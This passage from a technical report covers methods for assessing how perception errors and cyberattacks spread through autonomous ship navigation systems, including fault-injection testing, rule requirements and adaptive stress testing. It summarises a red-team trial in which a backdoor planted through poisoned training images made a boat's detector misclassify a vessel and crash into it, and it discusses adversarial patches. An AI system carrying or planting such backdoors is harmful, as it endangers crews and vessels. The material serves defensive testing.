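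A Bayesian network can represent causes that make several failures more likely without making them certain. Suppose the weather is bad in 10% of encounters. The camera then misses 50% of ships and the radar 10%, compared with 1% each in good weather. On average, the camera misses 5.9% and the radar 1.9%. If these misses were independent, both sensors would miss the same ship in 0.11% of encounters. Because bad weather affects both, the figure is 0.51%, more than four times as high. The network can also be used to infer causes from effects. If the camera has missed a ship, the weather is probably bad, and the chance that the radar misses it too rises from 1.9% to 8.6%.

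Probabilities of this kind suit weather and worn parts much better than attacks, because attackers choose when to act. An ordinary Bayesian network also cannot contain loops, so analysts who want to include the ship's own movement have to add a copy of the network for each time step.

**STPA** treats the vessel as a set of controllers that give orders and receive feedback. For each order, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or to stop it too soon. In the example encounter, the order is "turn to starboard":

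- The planner does not give it, because the target has no track.
- The planner gives it for a false target and turns towards a real ship.
- The planner gives it too late for a slow-turning ship to get clear.
- The planner ends the turn too soon, as happened in the Trondheimsfjord when a navigational aid looked like another vessel.

The analyst then looks for reasons why the controller treated its action as safe. This search identifies the case where the display works but the operator's only feedback comes from the tracker. STPA does not estimate how often such a case will occur, and its results depend on how well the analysts understand the vessel.

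**An attack graph** shows how an attacker could gain access to a vessel's systems. One path might run from the satellite terminal to the office network, through a badly configured firewall to the navigation network, and from there to the link between the detector and the tracker. The graph shows which firewall or password would block the most paths. It would not include fog, and it may omit an attacker who uses a printed pattern and never enters the network.

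An attack graph and STPA complement each other when analyzing an attack on object detection. The attack graph often ends when the attacker can alter an image, while STPA starts with the turn the ship failed to make. The error-transformation tables connect the two. If the tables show no way for an altered image to cause a missed turn, the attack may still be a security problem, but it isn't a route to a collision.

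### Published maps of ship systems

iTrust's guidelines contain the most detailed published risk count in this field. They combine FMECA, a form of FMEA that also ranks failures by how critical they are, with two catalogues of known attack techniques from MITRE, an American research organisation. ATT&CK covers attacks on computers and industrial equipment, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI. The method divides each system into its smallest parts and gives each possible attack on a part a risk value, based on its likelihood, its impact and how easy it is to detect. These values are then added up for the larger systems. A whole autonomous ship had more than 5,000 values.

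The system that builds the picture of the ship's surroundings had 427 low, 32 medium and 2 high risks, and was one of the two most exposed systems, along with the ballast water system. This supports the concern about perception, but the counts are a poor guide to which part could cause a collision. Sensor fusion has only 7 risks, all low, while the cranes have 13 low and 3 medium. But on the nine-module graph, 16 of the 20 routes to the autopilot pass through the tracker, where fusion takes place, so fusion can pass on errors from all the modules before it despite having few known weaknesses of its own.

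The threshold for a high-risk rating also looks arbitrary. iTrust rates a part as high-risk if it has any medium or high risks, or about 600 or more low ones. The radar, with 604, and the dynamic positioning controller, with 601, barely qualify. A slightly longer or shorter list of attack techniques could change such a rating even if the ship stayed the same.

The guidelines also describe in words how an attack can spread. An attacker tampers with the collision-avoidance system so that it reports false obstacles. The route planner then plans a dangerous route based on these reports, and staff at the control centre ashore approve it because they see the same false data. The risk count treats collision avoidance and route planning as separate systems, so it cannot show how likely this sequence is.

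In *Graph-Structured Data Analysis of Component Failure in Autonomous Cargo Ships*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a much larger map, with 12 systems, 1,262 failure modes and 6,150 paths along which failures can spread. For each failure, the map is meant to record the component, cause, effect and emergency response. It has too many paths to trace by hand, as can be done for the nine-module vessel.

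The map is based on published research that software collected and language models processed. Its makers chose this approach partly because most autonomous cargo ships are still in trials and real failure data are scarce. A path in the map is therefore a connection found in the literature, and widely studied topics probably have more paths than less studied ones.

A neural network classified entries in this graph with 73.5% accuracy. That figure measures how well the network sorted entries into categories, not how well the graph predicts failures at sea. A design team can use the graph as a checklist of failures it may have forgotten, but the team needs to check the graph's paths against the ship's actual wiring.

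*Application of PASTA Threat Modeling to ECDIS in Autonomous Ships* (Erbas, 2024) addresses more directly how an attack changes a manoeuvre. PASTA (Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis) is a step-by-step method for finding likely attacks, and ECDIS is the ship's electronic chart system. The thesis breaks the chart system and the decision software into parts and draws attack paths that end in breaches of the COLREGs. This is useful because many security studies stop at a compromised computer. One diagram covers adversarial attacks, and another covers violations of Rule 18, the rule on vessel types. These are possible paths from a desk analysis, with no measured rates.

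*Visualisation of cyber vulnerabilities in maritime human-autonomy teaming technology* (Walter, Vineetha Harish and colleagues, University of Plymouth, 2025) treats the vessel, its AI and the remote operating centre as one system. The researchers ran security tests on real examples of each and combined the results into a single case study, which they say highlights potentially devastating consequences. The tests are stronger evidence for the individual weaknesses than a desk analysis would be. But because each part was tested separately, the case study does not establish that an error would pass from one part to the next through the whole system.

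### What builders have to list and separate

Much of the information needed for a dependency graph should already exist for new ships. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members set technical standards for ships and inspect them, has cybersecurity requirements for whole ships (UR E26) and for individual systems (UR E27). Both apply to ships contracted for construction on or after 1 July 2024, including passenger ships and cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. They are only guidance for smaller cargo ships, so many small autonomous craft do not have to meet them.

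IACS's *Cyber resilience of on-board systems and equipment* (2023), or E27, sets out what documents each system needs. ABS's *IACS UR E26 and E27* (2023), a summary by the American classification society, explains that it is intended for outside equipment suppliers. They have to provide:

- a list of hardware, with the purpose, physical interfaces, system software and communication protocols of each item
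- a list of software, with its version and the hardware it runs on
- a physical diagram of devices and cables, including backup units
- a logical diagram of the data flows between components
- a description of every network connection to other systems, with its destination, data flows and protocols.

The logical diagram and the connection descriptions supply most of L. The physical diagram and the software list show when two modules share a computer or a cable, which L leaves out. The required lists do not cover what data the supplier used to train an object detector, so two cameras with the same blind spot can look like independent backups.

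IACS's *Cyber resilience of ships* (E26, 2023) requires the systems integrator, normally the shipyard, to combine the suppliers' lists into one inventory for the ship. The owner must keep the inventory up to date for the ship's life and record changes that affect how systems depend on each other. These records matter for a dependency graph, which becomes misleading if a software update adds a connection and nobody updates the graph.

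E26 also requires builders to divide the systems into security zones. Only explicitly permitted traffic may cross between zones. Navigation and communication systems must be in a different zone from machinery and cargo systems, and wireless devices need zones of their own. Required safety functions need separate zones with physically separate networks. It must be possible to disconnect a zone without stopping the main functions of the systems inside it. After the VL Prosperity case, Rob Lee described an arrangement in which navigation, propulsion and steering share one undivided network. A new ship with that arrangement would not comply.

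Zones make it harder for an intruder to reach the detector, but they do little to stop a perception error from spreading. The camera, radar, tracker and planner can all be in the navigation zone. Even if the autopilot is in another zone, the firewall has to let course orders through and cannot distinguish a dangerous order from a safe one. IACS also excludes system failures from its definition of a cyber incident, so these rules do not cover a detector that misses a ship in fog. A builder can meet every requirement and still install an operator display that depends entirely on the tracker.

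Singapore's guidance is voluntary and specific to autonomous ships. The Singapore Maritime Institute funded the first edition of iTrust's *Guidelines for Cyber Risk Management in Autonomous Shipping*, and Li, Yousaf and colleagues (2024) published a peer-reviewed paper under the same title. The guidelines concentrate on ships controlled from shore with nobody aboard. They divide such a ship into a shore control centre, communications, a ship controller and a navigation system, then divide these further. Collision avoidance, for example, is one of four parts of the navigation system.

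The guidelines recommend separate security zones at the control centre for operations, industrial systems and office computers, with firewalls that let through only necessary traffic. Operators should keep a list of approved Wi-Fi devices and obtain details of their suppliers' security controls. For collision avoidance, iTrust recommends dividing the network into zones and using redundant sensors to cross-check the data for false targets. A builder who follows this advice still has to check what the redundant sensors share, because an error in a shared compass will give two radars the same wrong position.

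## Testing the whole vessel with one module compromised

A dependency map lists the paths along which a detection error could reach the rudder. To measure how often errors get that far, engineers have to corrupt the detector's output, leave the other modules unchanged and observe how the vessel steers, a method called fault injection.

### What detector scores and recordings leave out

A detector's accuracy score cannot show how often its errors affect the vessel's steering. In the stop-sign experiments, a miss rate of about 70% led to failure in either every run or none, depending on which images the detector missed.

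Replaying recorded sensor data also tests the tracker and the planner. Engineers can delete a ship from the recorded detections and see whether the planner still orders a turn. But the recording is valid only until the software orders something the vessel didn't do on the day. Suppose own ship held its course in the recording and the software now orders a 45° turn to starboard. At 32 pixels per degree, the turn would shift everything in the camera image by 1,440 pixels. A minute later, own ship would be about 275 m from its recorded position.

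Recorded images don't change in response to the vessel's actions, so a replay can't show whether own ship would have cleared the target, met another ship or corrected its mistake after seeing the target from a new angle. Replay is an easy way to find the first wrong command, but studying what happens afterwards requires a closed-loop test, in which the vessel's actions change what its sensors detect next.

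### The same encounters, clean and corrupted

A paired experiment runs each encounter twice in a simulator, once with the detector untouched and once with an error injected at its output. The traffic, waves and sensor noise stay the same, so any difference between the two runs comes from the injected error.

To keep everything else the same, the simulator needs a separate stream of random numbers for each source of randomness, such as waves and noise. If the modules share one stream, an extra false box can use up a number and change every wave that follows. Running the clean version twice is a good check, because any difference between the two runs is noise in the test bench.

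The encounters should include head-on, crossing and overtaking situations, some with several ships or shallow water. One standard set is the 22 Imazu encounters, part of the test bench that Patil and colleagues extended for their March 2026 weather study. Twenty-two are too few to estimate a collision rate, so engineers also have to vary the speeds, angles and distances. They should run the encounters with target ships that never react, to measure what own ship achieves alone. A second set of runs should use targets whose simulated crews take late action, as Rule 17 requires when own ship fails to give way, to measure how often another ship prevents the collision.

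Each of the five error types needs its own measure of size.

| Injected error | Size |
|---|---|
| Missed target | Share of images in which the ship disappears |
| False target | Number of false boxes and their distance from own ship |
| Wrong class | Share of images with the wrong label, and which label |
| Wrong position or size | Pixels of shift, or pixels per minute for a drift |
| Late output | Seconds of delay, constant or growing |

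Engineers also vary how long the error lasts and when it starts. Measuring the start time back from the predicted collision makes sense because the same error matters far more when own ship has little time left to turn. The test run should continue after the error stops, since a false track can outlast the attack that created it.

Five error types, each tested with four sizes, four durations and four start times, make 320 versions of each encounter, or 320,000 corrupted runs for 1,000 encounters. At ten minutes each, the runs add up to about six years of sailing, but 100 computers that each simulate 20 times faster than real time would finish in just over a day.

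### Restoring correct data further along

To find out which route an error took, engineers repeat the corrupted runs and restore correct data at one later interface at a time. The correct data comes from a second copy of the detector and tracker, which runs alongside the first on uncorrupted data from the same moment. Engineers can't use data from the clean run because the ships' positions in the two runs soon differ. Using the ships' true positions would be less fair, because they are more accurate than any tracker's estimates and could make the vessel safer than it was in the clean run.

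On most vessels, the data branches between modules, so engineers can test each route separately. On the nine-module vessel, the tracks go to the risk assessment, the planner and the operator's display. Engineers can restore the tracks that reach one of these and leave the other two corrupted. If the modules formed a single chain, restoring the data at any link would prevent all the extra collisions, and engineers would learn little about the route. Engineers can also usefully do the reverse, corrupting a single link and keeping everything else clean. If that alone causes the collisions, a safeguard on another branch won't prevent them.

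Restoring the data partway through a run shows how late a safeguard can act and still prevent the collision. If correct tracks prevent the collision when they return 200 seconds beforehand but not when they return any later, any safeguard has to take effect by then. A remote operator who needs three minutes to take over would have to receive the alert at least 380 seconds before the collision.

### What to measure

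Engineers should fix the definitions and limits before they run the tests, or they could choose the ones that flatter the vessel.

| Outcome | Definition |
|---|---|
| Collision | The hulls of own ship and another vessel touch |
| Smallest distance | The narrowest gap between the hulls during the run |
| Late action | Own ship begins to manoeuvre later than a fixed limit, such as 30 seconds after it did in the clean run |
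| COLREGs breach | Own ship breaks the rule that applied to the ships' true positions and movements |
| Grounding | Own ship's hull touches the bottom |
| Needless manoeuvre | Own ship turns or slows although every real vessel would have passed safely |
| Time to recover | The time from the return of correct detections until the tracks and the course are back within fixed limits |

The software that checks for rule breaches has to use the simulator's true positions. If it used the vessel's own tracks, many wrong manoeuvres would look lawful, because the planner followed the rules for the situation shown in those tracks.

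A collision count alone would miss much of the harm, such as the hundreds of needless turns that false targets may cause without a collision. It would also favour a vessel that stops whenever its detections are uncertain, even if it blocks a shipping lane. The smallest distance to an obstacle is useful because every run produces a value, so engineers can detect a loss of clearance from fewer runs than they need to detect a rise in collisions. But a larger distance isn't always better, since it can result from a needless turn.

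### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team runs 1,000 different encounters in three versions.

| Version | Collisions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 0.4% |
| Detector compromised | 31 | 3.1% |
| Detector compromised, correct tracks restored | 5 | 0.5% |

The compromised detector adds 27 collisions, and restoring the correct tracks lowers the total by 26. Almost all of the added harm therefore comes from incorrect tracks. With correct tracks, the planner and the autopilot are about as safe as before, so a new safeguard should go at the tracker's output or earlier. Protection against attacks will not prevent the four collisions that happen without an attack.

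The fifth collision in the last row means either that the error has a second route besides the tracks, such as an overloaded computer that the detector shares with the planner, or that the test bench does not repeat its runs exactly. Otherwise, the restored runs would have the same collisions as the clean ones.

To test whether 31 differs from 4 by more than chance, the team compares the two runs of each encounter. Encounters in which both runs or neither end in a collision provide no information about the difference. Suppose three of the four clean collisions also happened with the detector compromised. That leaves 28 encounters with a collision only in the compromised run and one with a collision only in the clean run. If the attack had no effect on the risk, each of these 29 encounters would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven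 as 28 to 1 would be:

2 × (1 + 29)/2²⁹ ≈ 1 in 9 million

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The result depends little on the assumed overlap. Even if none of the four clean collisions happened again, the split would be 31 to 4, and the probability of a split at least that uneven arising by chance would be about 1 in 290,000.

It is more certain that the effect exists than how large it is. The difference is 2.7 percentage points, with a standard error of √(28 + 1 − 27²/1,000)/1,000, or about 0.53 points. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.7 to 3.7 points, or 17 to 37 extra collisions per 1,000 encounters.

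Comparing the restored runs with the clean ones gives a much weaker result. If all four collisions in the clean runs recurred in the restored runs, the two sets differ in only one encounter. This difference is not evidence of remaining harm, but at 95% confidence it is compatible with extra collisions in up to about 0.5% of encounters, which is more than the collision rate in the clean runs.

A vessel that has no collisions in testing can still collide later. If the true collision rate is p, the chance of no collisions in 1,000 independent runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so a team that sees no collisions can only claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.3%. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, it would need about 30,000 runs without a collision. These figures assume that the runs are independent, so 20 encounters run 50 times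 each with slightly different waves provide far less evidence than 1,000 different encounters.

Pairing reduces the number of runs needed to detect a smaller effect. Suppose an attack causes a new collision in 0.5% of encounters and prevents one in 0.1%, raising the collision rate from 0.4% to 0.8%. Detecting this increase with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 2,900 pairs of runs. Using different encounters for the clean and corrupted groups would take about 5,800 runs in each group.

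Sitorus and colleagues define the probability of failure as the expected share of runs that violate a safety requirement, given a model of the disturbances. The 3.1% in the example estimates this probability only for the mix of encounters and errors that the team chose. An attacker does not pick errors at random from that mix, so even when the average failure rate is low, testers still need automated search to find the worst errors.

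### Four kinds of test bench

The paired design can run on anything from a single computer to a real boat. More realistic test benches allow fewer runs.

| Test bench | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation | Rare collisions, over many thousands of repeatable runs | Faults in the suppliers' real software, if simplified models replace it |
| Co-simulation | Bad interactions between separately built modules | Delays on the vessel's real computers and network |
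| Hardware in the loop | Overload, lost messages, wrong timestamps and failed restarts | Rare events, and how real light and water affect the sensors |
| Sea trial | The effects of real sun, salt and waves, and how the boat really turns | Collision rates, or the outcome of exactly the same encounter without the error |

Co-simulation suits this kind of test well. In the system that Sitorus and colleagues describe, each module is a compiled unit that follows the Functional Mock-up Interface standard, so testers can insert an error between two modules without opening either. Testers can also swap in another version of the collision-avoidance module and repeat the same attacks.

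The modules exchange data only at set times, which can distort the results. If each module passes on its output one step later and a step lasts half a second, data that cross five interfaces arrive 2.5 seconds late. The real vessel may not have this delay. Repeating some of the runs with a shorter step would show whether the delay affects the results.

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, simulated sensors send data to the vessel's own computers and network. Of the four test benches, this is the first that can measure what happens when a flood of false boxes overloads a computer; in a simulation, somebody has to guess the resulting delay. But real hardware runs in real time, so the 320,000 runs would take six years on one test bench. A team can use simulation to pick the 300 most informative runs, then complete those on the hardware in about 50 hours.

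Researchers cannot let a large ship collide at sea just to collect data. One option is to have a real boat avoid a simulated ship, whose detections are added to the detector's output. The boat's movements and computers are then real, but a collision does no damage. Because the camera images don't contain the simulated ship, this setup can test an injected error but not an attack on the images themselves. Testing an image attack requires taking a boat out and showing its camera the attack.

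### Plymouth's red-team trial

Researchers at the University of Plymouth did this in 2023. A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission in order to find weaknesses. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, proposed a procedure called RED-AI, with a checklist for each of its five steps:

1. Agree with the owner on the scope, the access and the rules of the test.
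2. Gather information about the system and work out which attacks are plausible.
3. Carry out attacks and judge how likely and how harmful each would be in practice.
4. Report the weaknesses and recommend defences.
5. Test again after the owner has made changes, and repeat the tests as new attacks appear.

They tested RED-AI on Bauza, the uncrewed boat that later supplied the recordings for their DFCR defence. A person ashore normally steers Bauza by satellite link. If the link fails, a program called the dropout protection module takes over, using a YOLOv8 detector on the forward camera. The boat then continues its mission unless the detector finds any object, in which case it stops and waits for the link to return.

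The tests took place in Plymouth Sound, at a NATO exercise in Portugal and in a laboratory. For the riskier tests, the team put the same detector on a much smaller boat, Yellow Tin, and kept manual control of the throttle.

The most effective attack was a backdoor, a form of data poisoning that makes the detector misbehave only when a chosen pattern appears. The attacker needs access to the developers' training, validation and test images, and must later place a printed pattern on or near the target. The boat appeared to work normally until the pattern came into view. The detector then assigned the target vessel to a class that the software did not treat as an obstacle, and the boat crashed into it.

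Walter and colleagues' result is the closest published one to the missing experiment at sea, because an attack through the camera changed what a real boat did. It is only a partial substitute, because they describe no tracker or route planner between the detector and the decision to continue or stop. The error therefore did not have to get past the modules that might have removed it. They report the crash but not the number of runs, the distances, the collision rate or which of the two boats was involved.

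A paired version of the trial could be small. If a boat hit the target in all five runs with the pattern showing and in none of five without it, a split that clear would have less than a 1% probability of occurring by chance (Fisher's exact test). Sea trials can therefore confirm an attack that works nearly every time, though too few are run to measure rare failures.

The other attacks did not get as far. One altered the camera image, which lowered the detector's confidence in a boat from 0.82 to below its threshold of 0.3. Walter and colleagues considered this impractical at sea, partly because calculating a new alteration for each image takes too long at 60 images a second. That argument is weaker if an attacker prepares a single pattern in advance and applies it to every image, as van Lier and colleagues did with stored video of land vehicles.

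Another attack hid a vessel from the detector by adding a patch to its wheelhouse. Walter and colleagues rate patches among the most likely threats to Bauza, since an attacker needs no access to the boat. But they added this patch to the image digitally, and the detector's confidence in the vessel was only 0.57 before the attack, in rain and difficult light. The example is therefore weak evidence of how well a printed patch would work on a clearly visible ship.

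The red team also found that the boat had no second type of sensor to check the camera and no defences against adversarial attacks, and that the station had no specific policy for such attacks. The researchers tried a neural network that searches training data for poisoned images. It found 71% of them, and 88% of the images it flagged were poisoned. At those rates, it would miss 29 of every 100 poisoned images and wrongly flag about ten clean ones, so it is more useful for spotting a contaminated data set than for cleaning one.

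### Checking that injected errors are realistic

Injecting errors at the detector's output simulates an attack, but unrealistic errors can make a vessel look safer or more vulnerable than it is. To check whether the errors are realistic, engineers run known attacks against the actual detector, log every bounding box it reports, and compare the log with the injected errors. They compare how misses depend on distance, how long misses last, the direction of position errors, the detector's confidence, and whether other sensors produce errors at the same time.

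A test can match an attack's miss rate but get the length of the gaps wrong. Suppose a real attack hides a ship in half of the images, in gaps that average 20 images. A test that drops each detection independently with a 50% chance has the same miss rate, but its gaps average only two images. This matters if the tracker deletes a track after 60 misses in a row. If each of the attack's gaps has a 95% chance of continuing from one image to the next, which gives the average of 20, about 5% of them reach 60 images (0.95⁵⁹). In the test, the chance that a gap gets that long is 0.5⁵⁹, which is effectively zero, so the vessel would pass even though the attack can make its tracker delete the ship's track.

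Injected detections can match the logged ones statistically and still affect the tracker differently. Engineers should also feed both sets to the same tracker and compare how many tracks it loses, how soon it loses them, and how large the false velocities become. Finally, they can put the attack itself into the simulated camera images for a sample of complete runs. If the injected errors cause collisions in 3% of encounters and the attack on the images causes them in 12%, the injected errors are too mild.

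Results from sea trials help engineers decide how to inject errors. In the Plymouth trial, the position of the sun and the size and colours of the pattern affected how well the backdoor worked. Salt and water drops on the camera housing seemed to weaken both the attack and ordinary detection. An injected error that starts at a fixed distance and never flickers would exaggerate this kind of attack, though it may be a fair model of an intruder who controls the image stream. Testing some errors that are worse than any known attack is also worthwhile because attackers improve, but engineers should report those results separately.

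### The IMO's code for autonomous ships

Non-binding international rules now call for some of these tests. In May 2026, the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code). The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) confirms that it took effect as a non-mandatory code on 1 July 2026. According to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*, the committee plans to restart a working group in December 2026 to prepare a phase for gathering experience with the code. The IMO would then develop a mandatory version in 2028 and adopt it by 1 July 2030, to enter into force on 1 January 2032.

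The text, in the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), applies to cargo ships covered by SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety. It excludes warships and government ships on non-commercial service. The resolution invites governments to apply the text to ships under 500 gross tonnage as far as practicable, so operators of the small research and survey boats used in most of the published trials face little pressure to follow it.

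Approval of an autonomous ship has five steps: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. The applicant works through them with the authorities of the country whose flag the ship flies. The basic document is a concept of operations, which describes what the ship will do, where it will operate, and which tasks people and software will each handle. The standard at every step is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship.

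The code's chapter on risk assessment addresses cascading failures fairly directly by requiring an applicant who assesses one function to consider the consequences for the others. The assessment should cover systemic failures, which the code defines to include failures caused by unforeseen interactions or dependencies between parts. It should consider both single failures and foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, and rely mainly on independent layers of protection. STPA is one of the methods the code refers to.

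Before the design is approved, the applicant submits a plan for verification and validation. Among other things, this plan should consider:

- the functions and components with the highest risk
- the cybersecurity features that protect safety-critical components
- incorrect and unexpected inputs, including their order and timing
- how the system reacts to faults and failures
- fail-safe modes and fallback states.

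A paired fault-injection experiment fits this list well because four of the five error types are incorrect inputs to the tracker, and the fifth, late output, is an input with the wrong timing. The tests should progress from simulation and single components to integrated systems, with remote operators taking part in realistic scenarios. The code recommends simulations or model tests before a full-scale test, but simulation should not replace the full-scale test. A ship can start operating under a provisional certificate while its full-scale tests are under way, with extra protection and within an area and period that the authority sets.

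The code leaves the hardest decisions to the applicant and the authority. Its chapters on risk assessment and approval don't specify a number of test runs or an acceptable collision rate, or require a comparison with clean runs. The phrase "expected of a conventional ship" is also hard to turn into a test. If an authority took it to mean one collision in 100,000 encounters (an invented figure), an applicant would need about 300,000 independent runs without a collision to show this with 95% confidence. A less demanding authority could accept 1,000 runs without a collision, which at the same confidence would support only a limit about 300 times higher.

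After approval, the owner has to repeat the affected part of the risk assessment if a change to the ship's systems alters the concept of operations. Software updates that may affect compatibility, security or stability can also require a new survey. The code does not specifically mention retrained detectors, but retraining can change which ships a detector misses or introduce poisoned data, so earlier fault-injection results may no longer apply. The code also calls for complete logs of the ship's automated decisions to be kept for at least 30 days. After a near miss, engineers could use these logs to compare the detector's real errors with the ones they injected during testing.

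## Searching automatically for rare collisions

A fault-injection test can reveal only failures that arise from the encounters and errors it includes. Engineers who pick encounters by hand tend to pick those they already know are difficult. Choosing encounters at random avoids that bias but wastes most of the runs. If own ship collides in 1 of 100,000 random encounters, a set of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of including a collision.

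*Automatic traffic scenarios generation for autonomous ships collision avoidance system testing* describes a way to choose scenarios more evenly, by generating traffic with Sobol sequences, which are lists of points that fill a range without large gaps. Fixed rules then pick out the hazardous encounters. This method covers the starting conditions well, but it doesn't use the outcome of one run to choose the next.

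The outcome also depends on what happens after the encounter starts. In the example encounter, a radar that scans every 2.5 seconds completes 160 scans before the collision. For a single target, that allows 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, different patterns of detections and misses. Random sampling can cover only a tiny fraction of them, so an efficient search has to use the result of each run to choose the next one.

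### Three goals for a search

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three goals. In its notation, x is a sequence of disturbances, such as another ship's turns or a sensor's errors, and p(x) is the natural probability of that sequence. The simulator turns x into a run, f(x), and ψ is the safety requirement, such as "the ships never touch".

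Falsification looks for any failure at all:

find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

The symbol ∉ means here that the run breaks the requirement. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest natural probability:

x* = arg max p(x), subject to f(x) ∉ ψ

Failure probability estimation asks how often failures of any kind occur:

P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}]

The term in braces is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over disturbances drawn from p(x).

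Suppose only three sequences lead to a collision, with probabilities of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a billion. Falsification is finished when it finds any of them, while most-likely failure analysis has to find the 1-in-1,000 sequence. The failure probability is the sum of all three, about 1.1 in 1,000.

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, calculate that random sampling takes about 10¹⁰ runs to estimate a probability of one in a million to within 1%. Estimating the failure probability can still be worthwhile, because a method that maps out all the failures also finds individual ones and can rank them by likelihood, as *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) notes. Falsification takes less computation, but *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous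 Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that it tends to settle on a single failure and leave the others unexplored.

### How adaptive stress testing works

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe how they used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, while the US aviation authority was still developing it. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries out actions and gradually learns which ones earn the most reward. Here the agent plays against the system under test. Each step of a run goes as follows:

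1. The agent receives an observation, such as the positions and speeds of the vessels.
2. It picks a disturbance, such as a new course for another ship.
3. The simulator moves everything forward, and the system under test responds as it normally would.
4. The agent receives a reward, and the next step begins.

The reward has three parts. A run that ends in a failure receives a fixed bonus, and a run that ends without one receives −d, where d is the miss distance. A near miss at 50 m therefore scores higher than a pass at 2 km, which guides the agent towards failures. At every other step, the agent receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it picked, which is close to zero for ordinary behaviour and strongly negative for bizarre behaviour.

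Adding up the logarithms gives the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability. For example, ten moderately unusual turns with a probability of 0.5 each score 10 × ln 0.5 ≈ −6.9. Nine ordinary turns with a probability of 0.9 each and one swerve with a probability of 0.001 score about −7.9. If both sequences end in a collision, training favors the first, which is more probable.

Without this part of the reward, the search would produce mostly useless failures. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment. No software could avoid that collision, so developers learn nothing from finding it.

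The agent needs no knowledge of how the system works inside, and it can use various learning methods. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, found failures more efficiently than a tree search, and the failures it found were more likely to occur.

Lee and colleagues also developed a differential version, which runs two systems in parallel and looks for cases in which only one fails. They used it to compare ACAS X with the older system it was to replace. For a vessel, the two systems could be the clean and compromised versions from a paired experiment. The search would then concentrate on encounters in which the attack causes the collision and ignore those that would end in one anyway.

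### Target ships steered towards a collision

Sitorus and colleagues, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), the research institute SINTEF and the classification society DNV, applied the method to ships. They simulated own ship with two target ships whose routes the agent could change. They treated the collision-avoidance module as a black box and ran it as one unit in a co-simulation. The agent received the module's throttle and rudder commands, own ship's position and speed, and the relative positions and speeds of the target ships.

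An agent that adjusts a ship's steering at short, fixed intervals tends to produce jerky pursuits that no real crew would attempt. Sitorus and colleagues therefore let the agent choose only waypoints. It could give each target ship up to five waypoints, at angles of up to 30°, and the ship had to keep making progress towards its destination. The reward penalised abrupt changes of angle and encouraged courses that would intercept own ship.

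This definition of plausibility is looser than the original method's. The designers chose the bell curve behind the penalty and centred it on "no change", and the interception reward is designed to push the target ships towards own ship. The study is therefore better at showing that smooth-looking collisions exist than at ranking them by how likely they are at sea.

The agent needs memory because a single observation may not show whether the module has just selected a target ship or is about to switch to another. The module reassesses the danger at intervals, selects the ship with the highest risk score and responds only to that one until the next assessment. An agent that remembers earlier observations has a better chance of telling the two situations apart and timing the second ship's approach.

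Sitorus and colleagues compared three learning methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the agent's behaviour in small steps, and recurrent PPO adds a memory. Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses old data and encourages varied behaviour. They trained each method five times and counted how many of 100 traffic situations ended in a collision with own ship.

| Method | Memory | Mean collision rate | Lowest and highest |
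|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent PPO | Yes | 66.8% | 64–69% |
| PPO | No | 65.2% | 58–71% |
| SAC | No | 51.8% | 43–57% |

The evidence that memory helps is weak. The two PPO versions differ by 1.6 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of about 2.4 points, and plain PPO did better in three of the five trials. Results with memory were more consistent, but five trials are too few to be sure even of that. SAC clearly did worse on average, but in one situation it was the only method to cause a collision. It sent a slow target ship on a much wider interception course and then turned it sharply.

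The collision rate of two in three is weak evidence about real ships. The module was a simple demonstration with a known weakness, since it could respond to only one ship at a time, and the target ships had no collision avoidance of their own. Sitorus and colleagues also give no results for target ships that chose their waypoints at random, so it is unclear how many of the collisions random choices would have produced. Each training run took more than five days on average with 64 processor cores.

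The most useful result for developers came from changing the module, which originally turned to starboard to avoid a ship. When Sitorus and colleagues replaced it with a version that turned to port, the trained agent's collision rate fell from 68% to 19%. After they trained the agent further, using each version in about half of the runs, it reached a collision rate of 55% with either version.

The agent had learned to exploit the old version's behavior, so the fall to 19% alone does not show that the new version was much safer. Each time developers change the module, they have to retrain the search before they compare failure counts.

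### The stress tests of milliAmpere2

In *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel tested an earlier version of the navigation software of milliAmpere2, a small electric ferry. The ferry carried about 1,500 passengers across a canal in Trondheim, Norway, during a three-week trial in September 2022. The software's planner keeps the ferry on a fixed path and avoids other boats only by changing speed, up to 1.2 m/s in the tests. It updates its information about the other boats every four seconds.

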